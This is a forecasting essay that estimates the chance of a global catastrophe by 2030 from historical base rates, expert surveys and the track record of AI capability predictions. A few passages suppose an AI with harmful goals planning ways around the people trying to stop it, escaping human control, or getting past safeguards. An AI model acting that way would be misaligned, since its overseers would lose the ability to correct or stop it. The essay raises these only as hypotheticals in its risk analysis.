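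All 11 were wars, famines or epidemics, and many had several causes. Steinhardt argues that novelty alone can't raise a technology's risk far above these rates, because none of the many technologies invented since 1500 has by itself caused a catastrophe on this scale. He looks instead for features that a new technology shares with the causes of past catastrophes, such as the ability to copy itself or to reach the whole world at once. Engineered pathogens can copy themselves, and nuclear weapons make the worst wars more destructive.

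This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a technology is dangerous just because it is new. It is weaker against a technology built for mass killing, because most of the inventions in the comparison, such as spectacles and refrigerators, could not kill millions. It also depends on how one assigns causes. Artillery and aircraft contributed to the death toll of the world wars but did not start them.

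The count also has gaps. Recorded catastrophes become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because record-keeping improved. They have been rarer since about 1950, which Steinhardt suspects is due to better food production and fewer great-power wars. The improvement in food production will probably last, but the decline in great-power wars may not.

Samotsvety's 2024 forecasts use a much lower threshold of more than a million direct deaths in any one year of the next ten. The four-year figures below assume a constant risk.

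| Cause | Next ten years | Range of forecasts | Implied for four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18–40% | 10% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10–30% | 9% |
| Unintentional biological or chemical event | 2.4% | 0.8–10% | 1.0% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2–2.5% | 0.9% |

The narrow range for biological weapons is based on only three forecasts. War and natural pandemics have precedents from the past century, and the forecasters kept their forecasts fairly close to the historical rates. For example, two world wars in a hundred years imply an 18% chance of another within ten years. For biological weapons, one forecaster had only two possible events in 2,000 years to build a rough model from, which gave a probability of about 1.5%.

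These figures are higher than they look when compared with the 2025 study. The experts' baseline of 0.3% a year comes to 3% over ten years for accidents and attacks that kill at least 100,000 people. Samotsvety's two rows for human-caused events add up to more than 4%, even though those events must kill at least a million people within one year. Under Steinhardt's pattern, a threshold ten times higher should cut the probability to about a tenth. The pattern may not hold here, since he found that it breaks down for events that kill less than 1% of humanity. If it did hold, going from 100,000 deaths to 820 million would divide the probability by about 8,000.

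### When the hazard is changing

These base rates assume that the future will resemble the past, which there is reason to doubt for both hazards. Evans (2026) reports in *The threat of nuclear weapons is greater than ever* that every nuclear-armed state is modernising or enlarging its arsenal and that China's has doubled within a few years to nearly 600 weapons. About 2,000 US and Russian weapons are on high alert, which leaves each president four to eight minutes to decide whether to launch. Evans considers the important arms-control agreements dead or close to collapse. Massoud (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called this the most dangerous nuclear period in decades.

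Guterres and Evans both campaign for disarmament, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Some evidence also suggests less danger. The United States spent much of 2026 at war with Iran, and by the war's 186th day President Trump had ruled out using nuclear weapons, according to *Iran War Day 186* (Nicastro, 2026).

Forecasters can allow for a changing hazard by giving older years less weight, but this raises the estimate even if the world has become safer, because a shorter record moves the rule of succession's answer back towards its initial 50%. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the danger changed in 2022 and counts each of the 77 earlier years as half a year of evidence. The record shrinks from 81 years to 42.5, and the rule gives 2.2% for the next year instead of 1.2%. A forecaster who thinks the danger has doubled should instead multiply the old rate by two.

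Forecasters expect the risk from engineered pathogens to rise. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates yearly risks from the XPT's forecasts. The experts expected the yearly chance of a genetically engineered pandemic to be 0.17 percentage points higher in 2030–2050 than in 2023–2030, nearly double. They expected the yearly chance of a natural pandemic to rise by 0.07 points, or about half. They made these forecasts in 2022, before the virology results, and the uncertainty is wide. The 53 years without an engineered pandemic date from a time when making a dangerous pathogen took a skilled team, so they are weak evidence about years in which AI could give many more people the help such a team provides.

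## From rare-event base rates to the chance of an AI catastrophe

No AI system has caused mass death, so forecasters must take a base rate for an AI catastrophe from other hazards. Wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 imply about a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe in any four-year period. The rough chain of probabilities from a first nuclear strike to 820 million deaths gave about 0.05%. People who study AI risk disagree about whether figures like these are a sensible starting point.

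### The case for starting from past hazards

Dangerous technologies have seldom killed on a global scale. People have been able to describe plausible ways that nuclear weapons or genetic engineering could cause disaster throughout the 81 years since Hiroshima and the 53 years since genetic engineering began, but those disasters have not happened.

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen, so base rates are also a useful check on vivid stories. Suppose AI helps someone design a virus, a laboratory makes it, it spreads worldwide before anyone notices, and medicine fails to keep deaths below 10% of humanity. If each of these four steps has a 20% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a 0.16% chance.

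The historical rate is also a useful check on totals. Someone who gives AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by the end of 2030 must think AI alone is now more dangerous than wars, famines and epidemics combined have been on average since 1500. That could be true, but the claim needs evidence specific to AI.

### The case against

Unlike a bomb or a virus, an AI system with harmful goals might plan ways around the people trying to stop it. The wish to survive helps restrain the leaders who control nuclear weapons, but no one knows whether anything similar would restrain such a system. AI is also changing much faster than nuclear weapons did for most of their history, so a few years of safe use are evidence about systems that developers have since replaced.

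Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished 2026) that human extinction from AI has no usable reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. None of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether developers will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

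A different reference class can also give a very different answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the worried group's was 20%.

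### How each side can reply

People who favour base rates can accept that AI works differently and still use the past to judge how much evidence they need. Raising the probability of catastrophe from 0.05% to 1% takes evidence about 20 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Refusing to choose a starting probability doesn't avoid the problem, because governments still have to decide what to do, and doing nothing is also a choice. Risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed judgements from experts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers gave warnings before the launch without large statistical trials to support them.

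Critics can answer that a starting figure is of little use if it could be wrong by a factor of 100. Narayanan and Kapoor support numerical forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. But they object that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI make guesses look like the output of a tested method, and that governments can't use such guesses to justify costly restrictions to the public.

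The past is a better guide to some AI risks than to others. A person who uses AI to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, avoid detection and overcome public-health measures, so the history of such attacks is relevant. That history is much less relevant to AI that pursues its own goals. But the worried group's comparison with extinct animals is also weak evidence about 2030, because it doesn't indicate when a catastrophe would happen. That group's median year for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

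### What forecasters expected in 2022

The table gives median forecasts from superforecasters and experts in the XPT for several hazards, using the same 10% threshold for each. In every row except the last, the experts are specialists in that hazard.

| Cause of catastrophe | Superforecasters, by 2030 | Experts, by 2030 | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Experts, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.35% | 2.13% | 12% |
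| Nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 1% | 0.85% |
| Any cause | 0.85% | – | 9% | 20% |

The nuclear figures and the experts' total come from the Forecasting Research Institute, the latter from its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The AI figures come from a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute. The pathogen figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and only seven biology experts supplied them. The organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey, without discussion, because they feared that debating the question would spread dangerous ideas.

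Even the nuclear forecasters had trouble with base rates. Most started from a base rate of zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. One team noted that different starting points changed the answer by a factor of ten or more. The superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, only eight times their figure for a nuclear catastrophe. In the earlier chain through London, the ratio was about 90. Some of the difference may come from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Forecasters disagreed about whether even a global nuclear war would cause one.

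The superforecasters' median forecast of a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 depended heavily on their view that AI would progress slowly. Hadshar reports that they gave a median 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2030 that AGI exists. Assuming only AGI could cause a catastrophe, dividing the first median by the second gives about a 1% risk by 2030 if AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI were 14% and that risk stayed the same, the overall forecast would rise from 0.01% to 0.14%.

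The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. Their 0.01% therefore shows what people thought in 2022, but it is a poor starting point for forecasting 2030.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did little to bring the groups together, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This is a reason to be more careful with the experts' 12% for 2100 than with their 0.35% for 2030.

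Human survival until 2100 would hardly settle the argument either, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out, because both groups thought extinction from AI unlikely. The experts gave it only a 3% chance by then, and the superforecasters gave it about 0.4%.

### What LEAP's panel expected in 2026

LEAP asked about this again in a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median forecasts for a catastrophe caused directly by AI, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' median forecasts without either assumption, and forecasts from four AI models.

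| Forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median of four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute's headline was that rapid progress makes a catastrophe roughly five times as likely. That ratio holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is 12.5. Experts on both sides argued that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed 10% of humanity.

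The AI models' forecasts give some support to a figure below 1% for 2030, but they are not independent evidence, because the models were trained on human-written text that probably included many of the same arguments and forecasts. Their forecasts also varied more for later dates, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% for 2050.

Some prominent researchers are far more worried than the median expert, though their views barely affect the experts' medians. According to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives more than a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

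The experts' total for all causes is close to the historical rate. They gave a 4.2% chance of any catastrophe by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The rate since 1500, about 0.2% a year, implies roughly 5% and 14% for the same periods. The experts' total is slightly lower even though it includes a new hazard, so they must think other causes have become less deadly.

### Combining the scenarios

A forecaster who wants one figure for 2030 can weight LEAP's two conditional forecasts by the chance of each kind of progress. With the economists' 14% for rapid progress, and slow progress otherwise, the calculation is

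0.14 × 1% + 0.86 × 0.08% ≈ 0.21%

About two-thirds of this 0.2% comes from the rapid scenario, so the result depends mostly on that scenario's probability. The superforecaster behind Bayesian Investor gave it a 49% chance, which would raise the result to 0.5%.

The calculation leaves out moderate progress, which the economists considered more likely than either of the other scenarios. LEAP's summary gives no risk forecast for that case, but we can work out what it would have to be. The economists' three probabilities match the experts' overall 0.3% if

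0.386 × 0.08% + 0.474 × m + 0.140 × 1% = 0.3%

which makes m, the risk under moderate progress, about 0.27%. That lies between the slow and rapid figures, as it should, so the 0.2% and the 0.3% are compatible.

The inputs also come from different people. Economists supplied the 14%, and LEAP's AI experts, who supplied the risks, tended to think rapid progress more likely. The 14% is an average as well, whereas the risks are medians, and medians can hide a lot when opinions are far apart. Imagine three forecasters:

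| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if progress is rapid | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| B | 14% | 1% | 0.14% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 0.14%, but the average contribution is 3.4%, almost all of it from Forecaster C. The 0.2% is therefore a fair summary of what a typical expert thinks, but a forecaster who gives some weight to views like C's should use a higher number.

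### Fifty deaths or 820 million

The chance of an AI disaster depends enormously on how large it has to be. LEAP also asked about an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and, if it does happen, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Together these give

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 15%

so an event of this size by 2031 is about 50 times as likely, in the experts' view, as a catastrophe by 2030. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

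MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports much higher probabilities than LEAP's 0.3%, but for very different events. A panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. The survey counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or the collapse of privacy as catastrophic, so a wave of fraud could qualify without killing anyone.

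Harford suggests that we may be able to learn about larger disasters from smaller ones, which we can observe. This works if both have the same causes. Among the worst events since 1500, those ten times as deadly were about ten times as rare. A catastrophe that kills 820 million people is about 16 million times as deadly as an accident that kills 50, so if the same pattern held, a 15% chance of the accident would imply roughly a one in 100 million chance of the catastrophe. LEAP's 0.3% is some 300,000 times higher.

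The pattern was never meant for such small events, and LEAP's smaller event need not kill anyone. Even so, the gap is so large that the experts must be thinking of a different kind of catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or AI that people can no longer control, rather than an unusually bad infrastructure failure. A few more deadly software failures by 2028 should therefore raise a forecast of catastrophe only slightly, while even a failed AI-assisted attempt to start an epidemic should raise it much more.

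### Why the risks can't simply be added

AI could cause a catastrophe by making an existing danger worse. Hadshar reports that XPT participants who explained how AI might kill on a huge scale mentioned biological and nuclear weapons. If someone used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, forecasters might disagree about whether to count it as an AI catastrophe, a biological one, or both.

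Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.3% and the chance of an engineered pandemic on the same scale is 0.2%. If half of the pandemic risk comes from attackers who use AI, and the AI figure already includes those attacks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.4%. Adding the two figures gives 0.5%, which is too high because it counts the risk of AI-assisted attacks twice.

The XPT experts' forecasts may contain this kind of overlap. Their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens add up to almost 24%, but they put the chance of one from any cause at 20%. If the three risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 22%, because more than one could happen. Different experts answered each question, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

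Experts expect AI to raise biological risk, as the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic forecasts showed. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker could rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. It assumes that AI lets an extra tenth of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack. This would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Such an epidemic would have to be almost 600 times as deadly to count as a catastrophe here.

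Assuming rapid AI progress, LEAP's experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some experts argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought that nuclear war and natural pandemics would remain serious dangers independent of AI.

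Forecasters can avoid double counting by estimating the total first and then dividing it among causes, with one agreed rule for mixed cases. LEAP asked about catastrophes that AI causes directly, so its 0.3% estimate may leave out a nuclear war in which faulty AI advice was one of many causes. An estimate that included every catastrophe to which AI contributes should be somewhat higher. AI might also reduce other risks, for example by speeding up vaccine development, so the total risk may rise by less than the risk from AI does.

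### When the model behind a tiny probability may be wrong

A calculation can give a probability of one in 100 million, but the calculation itself may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that the report is flawed and the disaster happens, so the reader should put the risk at about 1,000 times the report's figure.

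Serious flaws in scientific work are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because their model had left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. A particle collider in New York ran for five years before two researchers noticed that its safety argument ignored survivorship bias.

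Arguments about AI are much less reliable than those in particle physics, so a 10% chance that an argument about AI has a serious flaw seems modest. The table assumes this 10% chance and a 1% risk of catastrophe by 2030 if the argument fails.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Estimate after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| One in 100 million | 0.10% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 18% |

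The first two estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, but after the correction they are almost the same. Once a model's answer is far below the chance that the model is wrong, lowering it further barely changes the corrected estimate. The correction also pulls very high estimates down. Someone who thinks the argument for 20% is as likely to be flawed as sound should lower that estimate to 10.5%.

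Most of the 0.1% comes from the assumed 1% risk if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues consider that risk the hardest quantity to estimate. If it were 0.01% instead, the first row would fall to 0.001%. Base rates are useful here because a forecaster whose theory of AI has failed still knows how often catastrophes have happened. Judgements such as the superforecasters' 0.01% may already allow for mistakes, in which case correcting for mistakes again would make the estimates too high.

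Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything that can't be proved safe. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster. This reply doesn't rule out AI risk, because people have described plausible ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper, and find that even with a 90% chance that they are wrong, the report's estimate of one in a billion should rise to about one in 10 million.

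Using several independent arguments for a conclusion can reduce the chance of error. Physicists gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, each of which still worked if the one before it failed. If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.1%. A sceptic about AI catastrophe by 2030 also has three arguments: AI will not be capable enough, safeguards will stop it, and killing 820 million people is physically very hard. But these could all fail together, because an AI much more capable than the sceptic expects would also be better at getting past safeguards and solving practical problems.

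## What the record of AI forecasts shows

One argument against an AI catastrophe by 2030 relies on a forecast that AI won't be capable enough by then. Most past forecasts of AI capability that can now be checked were too low. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy have a shorter record, and people who expected little change have been more accurate.

### First results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. These questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations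 below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

Both groups were too cautious about AI, and the superforecasters were more so. These are the probabilities they gave to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
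| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the olympiad's gold level in July 2025. That result favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 3.7, though neither group forecast it well. The four results are not independent tests, because the same advances in language models led to all of them.

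The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but not on climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. In both fields they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so their better results on AI may come partly from a tendency to expect a lot from their own fields.

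Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The group's median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the formula that extended the trend.

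The correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero, so neither people worried about AI nor sceptics can cite the tournament as proof of better judgement. But the tournament had so few questions about AI that it could easily have missed a modest correlation.

### A Millennium Prize problem and METR's time horizon

In LEAP's first surveys, in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The prize covers seven famous mathematical problems, and people had solved only one of them. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%.

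Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that several hundred other open problems followed within weeks. The experts' 60% forecast for such a result by 2040 therefore earns a small scoring penalty, but the timing was much more surprising. If the chance was the same every year until 2040, the forecast implied only about a 6% chance in the first year.

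LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. A survey that opened on 20 April 2026 asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

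From there, the horizon would reach 6.7 hours by the end of December if it doubled every seven months, which is METR's estimate of the trend from 2019 to 2025. If it doubled every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives, it would reach about 12 hours. Even at the slower pace, it would pass 8 hours in early 2027, earlier than the median superforecaster expected (2028) or the median expert (2030).

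The measurements are rough, so these errors are too. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than 8 hours, and METR estimated the other times. Equal increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the horizon's earlier growth may have come from this easier range.

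### Todd's scoring of four groups

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of published forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with the latest results. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP. For his own formal forecasts, he also checked whether the result fell inside the interval he had given.

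| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | LEAP's median expert: 75% by 2030; Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |
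| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He gives two reasons for his own errors. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he underestimated how quickly test scores rise when they are low and growing by a constant multiple. After a rise from 2% to 4%, he should have expected 10% to become 20%, but he expected something closer to 12%.

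The direction of these errors is clear, but the ranking of the groups is less certain. Todd chose which forecasts to include and graded himself, and he has argued since March 2025 that AI could advance very quickly. He did not score each group on a common set of questions. Superforecasters were slightly less cautious than experts about METR's time horizon, which doesn't fit his ranking. Some of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, so he judged them early.

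Three of the five results that Todd formally forecast fell within his intervals, and his other two forecasts were too low. LEAP usually asks for a 25th and a 75th percentile. If those were the ends of his intervals, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three of the five results to fall inside, so three hits are almost no evidence of how well calibrated he is.

Another group predicted benchmarks fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly early-career and worried about AI, who forecast results for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They predicted 62% on a cybersecurity test, where the score was 82%, and 88% on a software test, where it was 80.9%. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This half was about as accurate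 as those who expected it later, so accuracy on the 2025 benchmarks did not indicate who would be right about 2030.

A forecaster should therefore raise old capability forecasts, such as the XPT's, but shouldn't add the same correction to every new one, because many forecasters have already adjusted. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

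### Predictions that came too early

The most prominent predictions have often been wrong in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled 5 of its 11 predictions by September 2026 and marked 4 of them as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
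- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The only prediction that came true was the olympiad gold medal. The site picks out the most attention-grabbing predictions, and bold claims with near dates are the most likely to fail, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right.

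Todd judges company leaders' forecasts less harshly because he treats a late success as a small error. By his rule of thumb, what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months, so a delay of up to a year could triple the wait. If the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, something a leader now expects in four years would take four to 12, and a prediction for 2030 would become a range from 2030 to 2038.

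The best-documented example of a forecast that was too fast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its creators' own review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Slowing the scenario to that pace moves its final phase from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The 65% comes from averaging first within categories such as computing power, revenue and benchmarks, and then across them. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%, but nearly half of the predictions were about computing power. By October 2026, Todd was citing a pace of 70–90%.

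About six years before ChatGPT drew wide attention, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared the predictions with what had happened and judged them "just right" overall, neither too fast nor too slow.

### The shorter record on economic effects

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania considers the prediction that AI would improve very fast clearly correct. He treats the prediction that it would transform the world separately, and by late 2026 he saw no sign of the growth or job losses that such a transformation implies. Todd and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

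That success is weak evidence about 2030, because expecting no change over a year or two, as the no-change formula did in the XPT, is an easy way to be right. Most of the bolder economic predictions are for dates that haven't arrived yet. *2025 in AI predictions* finds that a significant cluster of the predictions people made that year were for very large effects by 2030.

AI companies' revenue is the main exception to the pattern of slow economic change. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Todd notes that *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

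AI revenue can beat every forecast and still be too small to affect national growth. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026 would have been about 0.3% of US output even if American customers had paid all of it. But if revenue tripled annually for three more years, it would reach $2.7 trillion, or 9%, so a forecaster who expects little economic effect by 2030 should expect revenue growth to slow sharply.

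Data from inside AI companies help explain how AI's test results can be so far ahead of its economic results. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% success in the companies' own work. It reports about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extending METR's trend gives estimates 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR bases task length on the time taken by people who are new to the project. A specialist might be up to ten times as fast, but the METR-based estimates would still be three or four times as long as those from the companies' own work.

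Naam also argues that AI's performance on real work is improving much more slowly than the forecasts imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. At these modest success rates, the length of task they could handle at least doubled in seven months, which matches METR's older trend.

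Agents that succeed only half the time may still add little value, because someone has to find the failures and redo the work. Success rates also varied by type of work. They were 79% for monitoring the training of a new model but 25% for writing the software that runs finished models, so a firm that needs both still needs people.

### How far a surprise should move each forecast

Suppose a new AI system achieves something that had a 60% chance of happening by now if rapid progress is under way and a 20% chance if it isn't. The result is three times as likely under rapid progress, so it should triple the odds. Starting from the economists' 14%,

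odds = (0.14 / 0.86) × 3 ≈ 0.49

which is a probability of 0.49 / 1.49, or about 33%.

The same economists expected growth to be only about 1 percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. Raising the chance of rapid progress by 19 percentage points adds 0.19 × 1, or about 0.2 points, to expected growth. The next table repeats the calculation with the economists' growth forecast for each scenario and adds two rare outcomes. For catastrophe, it uses LEAP's forecasts of 1% with rapid progress and 0.08% without. For transformation, it assumes a 7% chance with rapid progress and none otherwise. The 7% is invented, but it is within the range the economists' forecasts allow.

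| Forecast | Before the result | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 14% | 33% |
| Expected US growth per year | 2.47% | 2.65% |
| Chance of economic transformation by 2030 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.21% | 0.38% |

Expected growth barely changes because most of the economists' uncertainty is about what happens after AI becomes capable. A mathematical proof is evidence about capability, but not about how quickly hospitals will approve new software or whether firms will reorganise.

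A surprise changes the probabilities of rare outcomes by a much larger proportion than it changes expected growth, because most or all of those probabilities come from the rapid scenario. A forecaster may need to double the chance of transformation after a surprise, even if expected growth stays almost the same.

The factor of three is easy to exaggerate, because the rapid scenario also covers physical tasks and a breakthrough in mathematics is only partial evidence for it. Counting related results separately makes the error worse. If the same system also does well on a second mathematics test, tripling the odds again would raise the 33% to 59%, although the second result adds little new information.

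### When a capability result is also economic news

A forecaster who expects rapid progress to add 10 percentage points to growth should raise expected growth by 1.9 points after the same result, even with no new information about adoption.

The economists should also react more strongly to a result that removes one of the obstacles on which their forecasts depend, such as cheap robots that work reliably in ordinary buildings, or agents that can install themselves in a firm's systems and check their own work. Suppose such a result triples the odds of rapid progress, which raises its probability from 0.14 to 0.33, and also raises the growth that rapid progress would add from 1 point to 3. The expected contribution goes from 0.14 × 1 = 0.14 points to 0.33 × 3 = 0.99, an increase of about 0.85 points, which is more than four times the increase from the mathematical surprise.

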